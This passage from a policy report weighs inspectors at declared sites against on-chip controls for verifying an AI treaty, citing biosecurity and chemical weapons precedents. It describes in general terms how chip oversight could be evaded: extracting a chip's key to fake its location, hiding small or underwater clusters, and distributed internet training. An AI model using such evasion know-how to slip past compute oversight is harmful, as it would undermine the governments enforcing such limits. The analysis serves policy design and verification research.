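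The change applied to stocks that had been in freezers for years, so it imposed duties on universities and companies for material they already lawfully held, as a domestic rule for legacy chips would. Laboratories must keep inventories, report losses and admit inspectors, who normally visit at least once every three years. The FBI screens each person who will have access to the stocks.

Officials had planned for roughly 800 registrations, but fewer than half as many laboratories registered in the first years. About 230 organisations held registrations in the early 2020s. These figures do not show how many of the others destroyed their stocks, transferred them or never had any. Iowa State University had destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, before the new law, because of security concerns. Scientists later worried that the collection might have helped investigators trace the anthrax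 letters.

A chip rule would probably also lead small owners to give up their hardware, but they would have less reason to destroy it, because a university can sell its 64 H100s far more easily than it can sell anthrax. The authority would have to supervise those sales closely, or the rule might lead to more chips reaching smugglers.

The effect on research is better documented. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared publications about anthrax and Ebola with those about *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the programme. The number of papers and researchers in the select agent fields grew after 2002, and collaboration between institutions expanded. Research did not become concentrated around a few gatekeepers, as many scientists had feared it would.

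However, select agent research became much less efficient, with each paper requiring about two to five times as much US funding as before. Turnover among authors also increased, but not in the comparison field.

Registration and other security rules probably explain only part of the two- to fivefold increase in research costs that the study found. Federal spending on biodefence rose sharply in the same years, and some of that money paid for new buildings or for vaccine work that produces few papers. A sudden increase in funding can also lower the return on each dollar.

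Site-based controls should burden AI researchers less than biologists in at least one respect, because a researcher who loses a local H100 can log in to one elsewhere. A biologist who loses a local laboratory may have to travel to another or stop the work. The AI researcher's university would still have to pay for remote access and might be unable to place confidential data on outside machines.

Registration also did little to protect against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial, had sent the anthrax letters. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access. A licensed data center has comparable insiders, who can start hidden jobs or falsify logs.

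Inventories missed some old material as well. International agreement allows only two laboratories to keep smallpox virus. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The following year, the US Army learned that a registered site in Utah had been shipping live anthrax that its staff believed was dead for about a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories received samples. Inspections had not revealed the mistake because the site's records described what its staff thought they were shipping.

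A few forgotten chips would matter much less than a few forgotten vials of bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. The programme therefore has no minimum quantity for live pathogens. It exempts toxins below set weights because they do not reproduce. Since 2017, for instance, a researcher has been able to hold up to a gram of ricin without registering. The same reasoning supports a minimum cluster size for chips, which do not reproduce either. A finished AI model is more like a live pathogen because it is easy to copy.

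### Chemical weapons agents under quantity limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and includes nearly every country, uses quantity limits to confine the most dangerous chemicals it covers. These Schedule 1 chemicals include nerve agents such as sarin and have very few peaceful uses.

Each country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may have one main production site, called a single small-scale facility. It may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and further facilities to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It does not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

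The treaty also limits reaction vessels at the main site to 100 litres each, and the larger ones to 500 litres in total. Inspectors can therefore rule out military-scale production by checking the equipment, without watching every batch. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number of chips in a cluster or on the connections between clusters, since both restrict what an operator can do between inspections.

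A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, both must give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. The MIRI draft requires only 14 days' notice for moving chips, but it also covers moves within a country, which the chemical rule does not.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared fewer than 30 Schedule 1 facilities. The treaty's administrator, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has typically inspected 11 a year, enough to visit each one every two or three years. It has also made about 230 inspections a year at nearly 5,000 other chemical plants, or roughly one per plant every 20 years if spread evenly. An AI authority could likewise inspect the largest data centers most often, but it would still need a plan for clusters the size of the university's.

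The best-known violations occurred outside the routine work of these declared facilities. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined the treaty and promised to give up its chemical weapons. In 2018, attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In both cases, inspectors could verify what a government had declared more easily than they could find what it had left out.

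The treaty allows any member to request a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. As of 2025, no member had done so. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand one in return. A right to search for hidden chips would be of little value if governments were equally reluctant to use it.

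Lists of controlled items also go out of date. Members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only after the attack in England, and the change took effect in 2020. Investigators found that Syrian forces had also used chlorine as a weapon, but none of the treaty's schedules include it because industry and water treatment depend on it. A list of controlled AI chips would need frequent updates as new designs appeared, and consumer graphics cards would be hard to list for much the same reason as chlorine.

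Confinement was acceptable for sarin partly because almost nobody had a commercial reason to own it. For chemicals with larger civilian markets, the Chemical Weapons Convention required declarations and occasional inspections but left the chemicals in thousands of private plants. AI chips are commercially much more like those chemicals than like sarin, so a register of chips is more realistic politically than forcing owners to move them.

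Chips can also be used remotely. Keeping a nerve agent inside a guarded building prevents outsiders from using it, but someone in another country can train a banned model on an H100 that stays in its rack with every seal intact.

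## Can oversight of sites replace controls built into chips?

A secure on-chip mechanism could stop a remote user from training a banned model even with no guard at the site. Older chips lack such a mechanism, so governments have to decide how far inspectors can substitute for it in the meantime.

### MIRI's case for gathering the chips first

Scher and colleagues would centralise chips because they think no other method is ready. They claim that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. Asking owners to volunteer their chips would not be enough, because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Governments therefore have to find the chips.

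Remote checks cannot replace that search, because owners could refuse to install the firmware or exploit flaws in current chips. Inspectors would need to get access to the chips and keep watching them. Scher and colleagues conclude that gathering the chips at declared sites is "currently the only feasible option" short of destroying them.

The argument for giving inspectors access is stronger than the argument for moving the chips. Inspectors can visit a data center with 10,000 H100s, and the MIRI draft would let it stay where it is. Chips have to move only if they are spread over more buildings than inspectors can cover. The case for relocating the university's 64 H100s therefore depends on how many similar basements exist and how much harm 64 chips could do. A government that only wanted to stop smuggling could leave them on campus, list them in a register and make a few surprise visits.

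Scher and colleagues also favour centralisation because, if a country broke the agreement and raced to build a superintelligence, other countries could disable a few large sites more easily than many small ones. This reason would still apply once chips had secure built-in mechanisms, so MIRI might want the chips to stay in declared sites even then.

### Seven jobs compared

The table compares what inspectors can do with legacy chips as they are and what a mature on-chip mechanism could do.

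| Job | Inspected site | Mature on-chip mechanism | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving location | Exact, while someone is watching | Approximate, whenever the chip is online | Site for the building; chip for the country |
| Metering use | Estimates from power, logs and re-runs | Signed counts from each chip | Chip |
| Blocking forbidden work | Slow links between groups of chips | Limits on cluster size or unlicensed jobs | Chip |
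| Disabling a chip | Cut the power and guard the chip | Let its licence expire | Site today; chip after theft or seizure |
| Protecting secrets | Inspectors may see code, data and layouts | Confirms compliance without the details | Chip, if both sides trust it |
| Resisting a hostile state | Works until the state expels inspectors | Works until the state breaks the mechanism | Site today |
| Scaling to many sites | Every site adds staff and equipment | The same servers and software cover many sites | Chip |

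### Proving where a chip is

*Location Verification for AI Chips* found that the most promising on-chip method is timing a chip's reply to a server. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther from the server.

When a chip's location is estimated from a signal's round-trip time, an unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond adds 30 kilometres, or nearly 20 miles, to the possible distance, because light can travel that far and back in that time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking, puts the figure at about 50 miles. Neither level of accuracy would reliably distinguish a data center in Johor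 Bahru, Malaysia, from one across the strait in Singapore. An inspector can identify the rack that holds a chip, but needs cameras or seals to know that the chip stays there.

The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed a location check, because a dummy server has no key to sign a reply with. A real chip's failure to reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be broken, switched off or on an isolated network, as chips at military sites often are, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

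The key is also the method's main weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A smuggler could, for instance, load it onto a small device near the server, and that device would answer while the chip ran in another country.

### Metering, blocking and disabling

A secure meter would count a chip's activity, such as its clock cycles, and sign the total. Inspectors would no longer have to infer computation from electricity use, a method that left room for much hidden work in the A100 experiments. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could report some of the chips in a training run and conceal the rest. An accurate total for 10,000 chips is of little use if another 1,000 took part unreported, so the authority would still need to know how the cluster was wired.

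Built-in controls have a clearer advantage in blocking forbidden work, because inspectors may detect it too late. A site with 10,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 28 hours, and its operator could copy the finished model before the next weekly audit. Inspectors can prevent some training by slowing the links between small groups of chips, but this also slows permitted jobs that need many chips.

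A limit inside the chip could be more selective. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the manufacturer assembles chips into fixed groups, and each chip can exchange data quickly only with others in its group. In the other, each chip has a cap on how many others it may connect to, and a regulator can raise the cap for an authorised job.

The H100 is poorly equipped for the second design. One way to enforce a cap is to encrypt the fast links between GPUs. The H100 has hardware that encrypts its traffic with the server's main processor, but it would probably need more hardware to encrypt those links. Chips could instead check one another's identity from time to time, but this would be less secure. Under either design, an attacker might need to compromise only a few chips, which could then carry training results between groups that are meant to stay separate.

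Some misuse would escape both inspectors and built-in controls. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A licensed operator that knows its customers has a better chance of telling the difference.

Inspectors can disable a legacy chip by cutting its power and guarding it, but only while they control the building. An operating licence built into a chip would expire even if thieves or a hostile government had taken the chip. Large clusters would need very short licences. If each licence allowed a fixed amount of computation, 10,000 stolen H100s could together complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run unless each chip's allowance was below 10²⁰ FLOP, which an H100 uses up in 28 hours. The regulator would have to renew these licences about once a day, and a fault in the licensing system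 could quickly stop honest users' work. A small cluster, such as the university's, could have licences that last six months.

Nvidia's location software has no kill switch, according to Wccftech, and the pending Chip Security Act would not require one. Foreign buyers might refuse chips that had one anyway. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip had location tracking and remote shutdown, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts, so they are not good evidence that the features existed. But China's response shows why a switch that only Washington controls could help enforce export rules and still be useless in a treaty with Beijing.

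### Secrets and hostile governments

On-chip mechanisms could confirm compliance without showing anyone the code, so they could protect secrets much better than inspectors can. However, a FlexHEG guarantee processor would have access to all of a chip's traffic, so a hidden flaw in it could expose more than an inspector would see. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

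Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one remedy, that rival blocs supply overlapping parts. Each chip might have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs disagreed. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure, or each could supply its own, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the duplication if, for example, it raised the overhead from 5% to 10%.

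A hostile state could attack the controls in a chip by working on it in a laboratory for months, or it could end oversight of a site by ordering the inspectors to leave. If it expelled them from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours. Other governments would at least know something was wrong, whereas they might never learn of a successful laboratory attack. Since current chips offer little resistance to such attacks, inspection is the better protection against a state today. But it protects other countries only if they can respond quickly to the warning.

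### How long would secure mechanisms take?

Scher and colleagues take their main estimate of development time from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The estimate is for mechanisms that must withstand a capable state that might attack them in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Ideal solutions would take two to five years, while less secure but potentially workable ones could be ready in months.

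More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and estimated that development would still take two to five years. They guessed that retrofitting tracked chips would take another one to two years. If serious work had begun in late 2025, the retrofitting would therefore finish three to seven years later, between late 2028 and late 2032. Producing new chips with the mechanisms built in, rather than retrofitting existing ones, might take four years after development.

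*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more optimistic in November 2024, suggesting that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Two years have passed, and no developer appears to have announced a tested version that is ready to install. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, which covered how long the engineering would take and did not predict that anyone would fund it.

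Location checks have advanced faster. In 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that uses network delays to work out which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, but it did not give a start date or list the chips the requirement would cover. By November 30, 2026, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if each GPU equaled three H100s, the total would be little more than 1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

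The tool can monitor an H100, but Nvidia lists attestation, a signed proof that the chip is genuine and unaltered, only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The limitation seems to lie in the service rather than the chip, because Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for proving the identity of a single chip from the H100's generation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

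In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, estimates that Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update and fairly little work. The article also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could provide good accuracy worldwide. Many H100s could therefore have basic checks long before 2028, if their owners agreed to install them.

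This progress is in the "workable in months" category but does not meet the standard behind the two-to-five-year estimate. Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not have revealed a Chinese company renting H100s in Malaysia. Scher and colleagues' pessimism looks somewhat dated for smuggling but still reasonable for a treaty between rival states.

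Secure enclosures are less developed. Petrie and colleagues describe theirs as a design, and no enclosure around a full AI server seems to have withstood a state-level attack in a public test. They think early versions might rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras, and might wipe the server's start-up code if someone opened the enclosure. Inspectors would install much the same equipment at a declared site, so the first enclosures would save less human work than the mature design.

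Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers, so engineers might not have to open every chip to retrofit it. The university might then need eight cards for its 64 H100s, plus seals to stop anyone from bypassing them. Such a card could control traffic between servers but might monitor little of the traffic among the eight chips inside one server. This limitation would matter less for the university than for an authority worried about very small clusters.

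### The case against relying on inspectors

Petrie and colleagues think a trusted third party could solve many of these problems by inspecting AI developers and reporting only whether they complied. But rival powers would struggle to find one they all trusted, and intrusive visits could spread technology and intensify the competition the agreement was meant to calm. Petrie and colleagues also concede that simpler methods might make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough. Site oversight is therefore most likely to replace on-chip mechanisms between friendly governments, which need both the least.

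Continuous oversight also takes many people. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that ratio, 1,000 declared sites would need 2,000 inspectors, and round-the-clock coverage would require several times as many. An on-chip system is expensive to develop, but extending it to another building costs little.

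Remote monitoring equipment could narrow the gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. But in a data center, a camera can show that nobody has opened a server, but not what the server has computed. Someone also has to review the alarms, repair the equipment and visit the site when it fails.

Inspectors' failures tend to stay local, which is an advantage over controls built into chips. If an operator bribes an inspector, the authority loses control of one site, whereas a flaw in a guarantee processor that can be exploited remotely may make every chip with that processor vulnerable at once. A flaw that requires physical access would spread more slowly, but it could still affect thousands of chips in a hostile state's own data centers.

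### Why built-in controls would still need site visits

FlexHEG's designers still expect to need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie would extend their registry and random visits to sealed chips, which inspectors would also check for tampering. The chips could record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain those gaps, which might only be due to a power cut.

They argue that a registry would be unnecessary if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips blocked every violation without any need for punishment, and nobody was worried about misuse of chips that lacked the mechanism. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first came to depend on FlexHEG. Legacy chips alone would violate the third.

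Most retrofitting also depends on finding the chips first, so registering legacy chips now would be useful whether an authority later confined them, retrofitted them or left them alone. This is a good reason to start with registration, even for people who doubt MIRI's wider argument.

Once chips had location checks, inspectors could spend less time counting them. A university's servers, for example, might answer a signal from another server every day, and an inspector would visit only if one stopped answering or was randomly selected. Nvidia already combines location checks with inspections. It says it will keep visiting customers to check that chips are in permitted locations, even as it extends its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

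### When could chips leave declared sites?

Scher and colleagues expect strong on-chip mechanisms to allow remote monitoring once the technology is mature. An authority would need to decide what counts as mature based on which checks it wants to stop. For example, evidence that location checks work would justify fewer visits to count chips, but not an end to checks on what the chips compute.

For a treaty, rival governments would first need to examine the design and hear the reasons for each choice, since a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary engineering decision. Aarne and Petrie also propose that international observers supervise production of the security parts. This is impossible for chips that have already been made, such as an H100 from 2023. The nearest substitute is to take apart a sample of old chips and compare them with the manufacturer's design documents.

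Teams of attackers, including intelligence agencies, could then try to defeat the retrofitted servers for a reward. The authority should consider how long an attack takes as well as whether it works. If the best team needed three months in a laboratory to extract a key, monthly visits could reveal the missing server before the attack was complete. If the team could extract the key overnight in the data center, the chips should stay under guard.

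Inspectors could also test the mechanism at declared sites by hiding banned jobs among ordinary ones and checking whether it reported or blocked them. If it caught every one of 300 randomly chosen test jobs, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar jobs. But the trial would provide little evidence about whether the mechanism could catch jobs disguised in ways nobody had thought to test. Sampling hardware has the same limitation, because it can find faulty devices when the design is sound but may miss a flaw that all the devices share.

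Release could start with small clusters, where a failure would do the least damage. The university's servers might return to the basement with sealed network cards, daily location checks and occasional visits. The authority should keep the register and the power to recall the chips, because an attack discovered later could invalidate the evidence for releasing them. The MIRI draft's reason for keeping hardware easy to disable would weigh against releasing larger clusters, even if the mechanism passed every test.

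Algorithmic progress could also make release harder to justify. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, 64 H100s could do after three years what took about 1,700 at the start. A mechanism that seemed adequate for the university in 2025 might not be adequate in 2028. The treaty's research restrictions aim to prevent this, but export controls include no such restrictions.

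Convincing evidence that the mechanism works may never come. Owners would want an end date for confinement, but a fixed date would release the chips even if the mechanism didn't work. Without a fixed date, the authority would have little reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise would be regular public reviews, with the purpose of confinement determining whether chips stay confined by default. Under a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophic training run, they would stay confined until the evidence was good enough. Under a rule against smuggling, they would be released unless officials could justify keeping them confined.

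Confinement would probably be permanent in practice for many H100s. Nvidia sold large numbers of them in 2023 and 2024, so they would be four to nine years old if a retrofit arrived between 2028 and 2032. Owners might prefer to trade them in for newer hardware with built-in controls rather than retrofit them. If new chips still lacked controls that rival governments trusted, each year's production would add to the stock of confined chips, and the inspectors would need long-term funding and staff like those of a nuclear agency.

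## Which chips would stay outside, and how long would they matter?

Inspectors can oversee only the chips their authority knows about. The MIRI draft would exempt any cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and it would miss larger ones that a government or smuggler had hidden. Gaming cards and small clusters that train a model together over the internet would also be hard to cover. The chips left outside may matter less as newer ones outnumber them, or more as developers learn to do more with each chip.

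### Smaller clusters are harder to find

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each search method would be for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The table shows some of their ratings for a government searching its own territory. A dash means they do not expect the method to help.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
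| Interviews and human sources | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | – | – | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |

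Inspections rate well at almost every size, but inspectors need to know which building to enter. Methods for finding buildings from a distance stop working below some size between 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents.

For checks on another country, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful down to 16 chips. This looks optimistic, because they rate the same records as only somewhat useful to the country's own government at that size, even though that government could see all the records and foreign inspectors might see only samples.

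The ratings are judgements, but Koopmanschap and Barten give physical reasons for much the same pattern. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, although the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hotel's or a hospital's, while the equipment for 100 resembles the packaged air-conditioning units that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

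They also cite a test in which software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centers. A steady 10-megawatt load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is similar to that of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the chemical weapons inspectors' pace of about 240 visits a year, visiting every data center above 10 megawatts once would take between one and six years, and visiting every one above 0.1 megawatts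 would take at least 40.

Clusters in the uncertain middle of this range can already exceed the treaty's ceiling. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. The run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, or 792 chips, and should use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Anyone can follow Marin's progress online, but a secret run on the same hardware would draw only one to two megawatts, well below the level at which satellite detection is reliable.

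The university's 64 H100s would be almost impossible to pick out from outside the building. An authority would learn about them from a dealer's invoice or from the university itself.

### Could someone hide a large data center?

A site that its owner is trying to hide is harder to find than one that nobody has looked for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

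Koopmanschap and Barten base their rough ceiling on hidden capacity on ownership records. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, analysts had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The ceiling is loose because one owner is unlikely to have all of those chips in one place.

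Analysts can also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. They had matched only about 15% of the chips to particular sites, although they had looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are an obvious way to supply a hidden site. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. It estimates that between 10% and 80% of diversion ever becomes known.

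Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images with inspections and documents from the companies that supply data centers, which need many specialised parts besides chips. They would also check that declared data centers have no concealed rooms, much as nuclear inspectors check the design of nuclear plants. But they think sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have strong security would be hard to detect with these methods.

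*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centers at the scale that frontier training requires. People would still have to install and maintain the machines, which would give investigators a chance to notice.

None of this gives a reliable probability that a hidden site would be found, because much depends on intelligence agencies, whose abilities are secret, and on people who reveal what they know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which shares an author with the MIRI draft, rates the use of spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

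If every new chip goes to a monitored site, nobody can add to the hidden stock, so the authority has to find only chips that existed when the agreement began. Anyone using a site that the first search missed also has to keep it secret for as long as they use it, which gives the authority more chances to find it.

### Gaming cards

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. Under the MIRI draft, memory counts as well as speed, and 41 of these cards have more memory than 16 H100s, so 41 in one place would form a covered cluster. A visual-effects studio might own that many without doing any AI research.

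Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt such cards. Large companies already avoid using them in data centers for legal and practical reasons, even though they are arguably better value. There are probably too few for anyone to build an enormous cluster, and a buyer who took a large share of the supply would attract attention. If officials wanted more assurance, they could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales. They could also put a small tax on features such as fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to make most new cards less useful for AI, as games consoles already are.

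The exemption is less convincing for misuse that needs little computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use gaming cards to run or modify models, but expect that criminals would rarely get hold of a powerful model. However, many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP are already free to download. A group of volunteers has also trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters by splitting it among their machines, a method that works with cards that have little memory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis and say that others should study whether these cards could be used to break an agreement.

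Aarne and Petrie concede that even small amounts of computing power might turn out to threaten international security. Even then, they would not expect much from restricting new cards, because governments could not realistically recall the ones people already own. This is a good argument against registering every gamer, but a weaker one for ignoring a room with hundreds of cards, which an authority could regulate without affecting anyone who owns one or two.

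### Small clusters linked over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that large developers have already trained several frontier models by combining computing power from multiple data centers. This does not necessarily make the chips harder to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen enormous sites, and expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Developers may have more reason to combine sites later. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that developers could use more clusters if runs stop getting longer.

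Training over the ordinary internet is a more serious problem for inspectors, because each participant might have only a server or two. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs in December 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

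Epoch AI estimates that these networks could grow another 30- to 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with Bitcoin's network and with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. It still considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

They are much closer to MIRI's ceiling. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using participants who could join and leave freely. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

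- Total computation: 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about half the amount that the treaty would ban and 48 times the amount that would require approval. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach the banned amount in about three months.

The resulting model is decent for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6% to LLaMA's 84.3%. The models' data and training methods differ, so the comparison is inexact, and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. The run is good evidence that training over the internet works at this scale, but not that it can produce a model that matches current ones.

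Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, which is over the limit in the MIRI draft, so the draft would have covered every participant. Eight H100s are well under that limit.

Spreading training out also wastes computation. Splitting one group of chips into eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the computation by a third, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 groups might need six times as much computation as a centralised one. By the same extrapolation, 100 groups of 16 H100s would need about 18 days to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run that would take 1,600 H100s in one building about a week, and that delay would not deter many people.

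Under the MIRI draft, the participants' chips would count as one cluster, so such a run would be illegal without approval. Enforcement would depend on finding the participants. An open project is easy to notice because it has to advertise for them. A secret one would need owners who trusted one another and would probably stay much smaller.

Some critics think these developments undermine the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Milton Mueller's view that AI computing is just distributed computing, which governments could not realistically control in full. The paper also warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Epoch AI's figures suggest this is unlikely before 2030, but that is little reassurance if a treaty sets its ceiling far below the frontier.

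### Do old chips fade in importance?

Today's chips will soon make up a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, today's chips will account for about 6% of it in three years (1 ÷ 2.5³).

Most of those chips will still work, however. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, and faulty GPU memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is a yearly rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips. Even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years and about half after seven. Technicians can repair some faults, but chips may also fail more often as they age.

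Companies assume a similar working life in their accounts. In 2025, Meta spread the cost of its servers over five and a half years and Alphabet over six. These are accounting estimates, and a chip can keep running after its owner has written off its cost.

Old chips can also work alongside new ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested a training method on a mix of Google's AI chips, the slowest of which was 18% slower than the fastest. Groups of chips did not have to wait for one another, so the slower chips could contribute without delaying the rest. The test model had only 2 billion parameters, but the method is meant to let developers get extra computing power from older chips.

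Better algorithms have a larger effect than chip failures on how long these chips would matter. MIRI cites an estimate of threefold progress a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. After three years, an old chip could do the work of 3³ = 27 such chips today, or 6³ = 216 at the faster rate. The table shows how long unmonitored clusters would take to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves today.

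| Cluster | Today | In three years, at threefold a year | In three years, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 27 days | 3.4 days |
| 64 H100s | 6 months | 6.8 days | 20 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 11.7 days | 10 hours | 1.3 hours |

At the slower of the two rates, today's chips could together do about 20 times as much useful work by then as they do now, even if a quarter of them had failed.

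Small or old clusters may gain less than this. Some improvements help only in large training runs, and others rely on features that older chips lack, such as 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. MIRI's research restrictions might also slow these gains, but a rule that covered only hardware would not.

### Does the share matter, or the amount?

Gomes, who would exempt old chips, expects their share of the total to shrink, while Barnett worries about how much the leftover chips could do. Both can be right. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would fall another 125-fold behind the frontier in three years. But if the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, that cluster would by then need only 12 days to produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train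 today, which is 27 times MIRI's ceiling.

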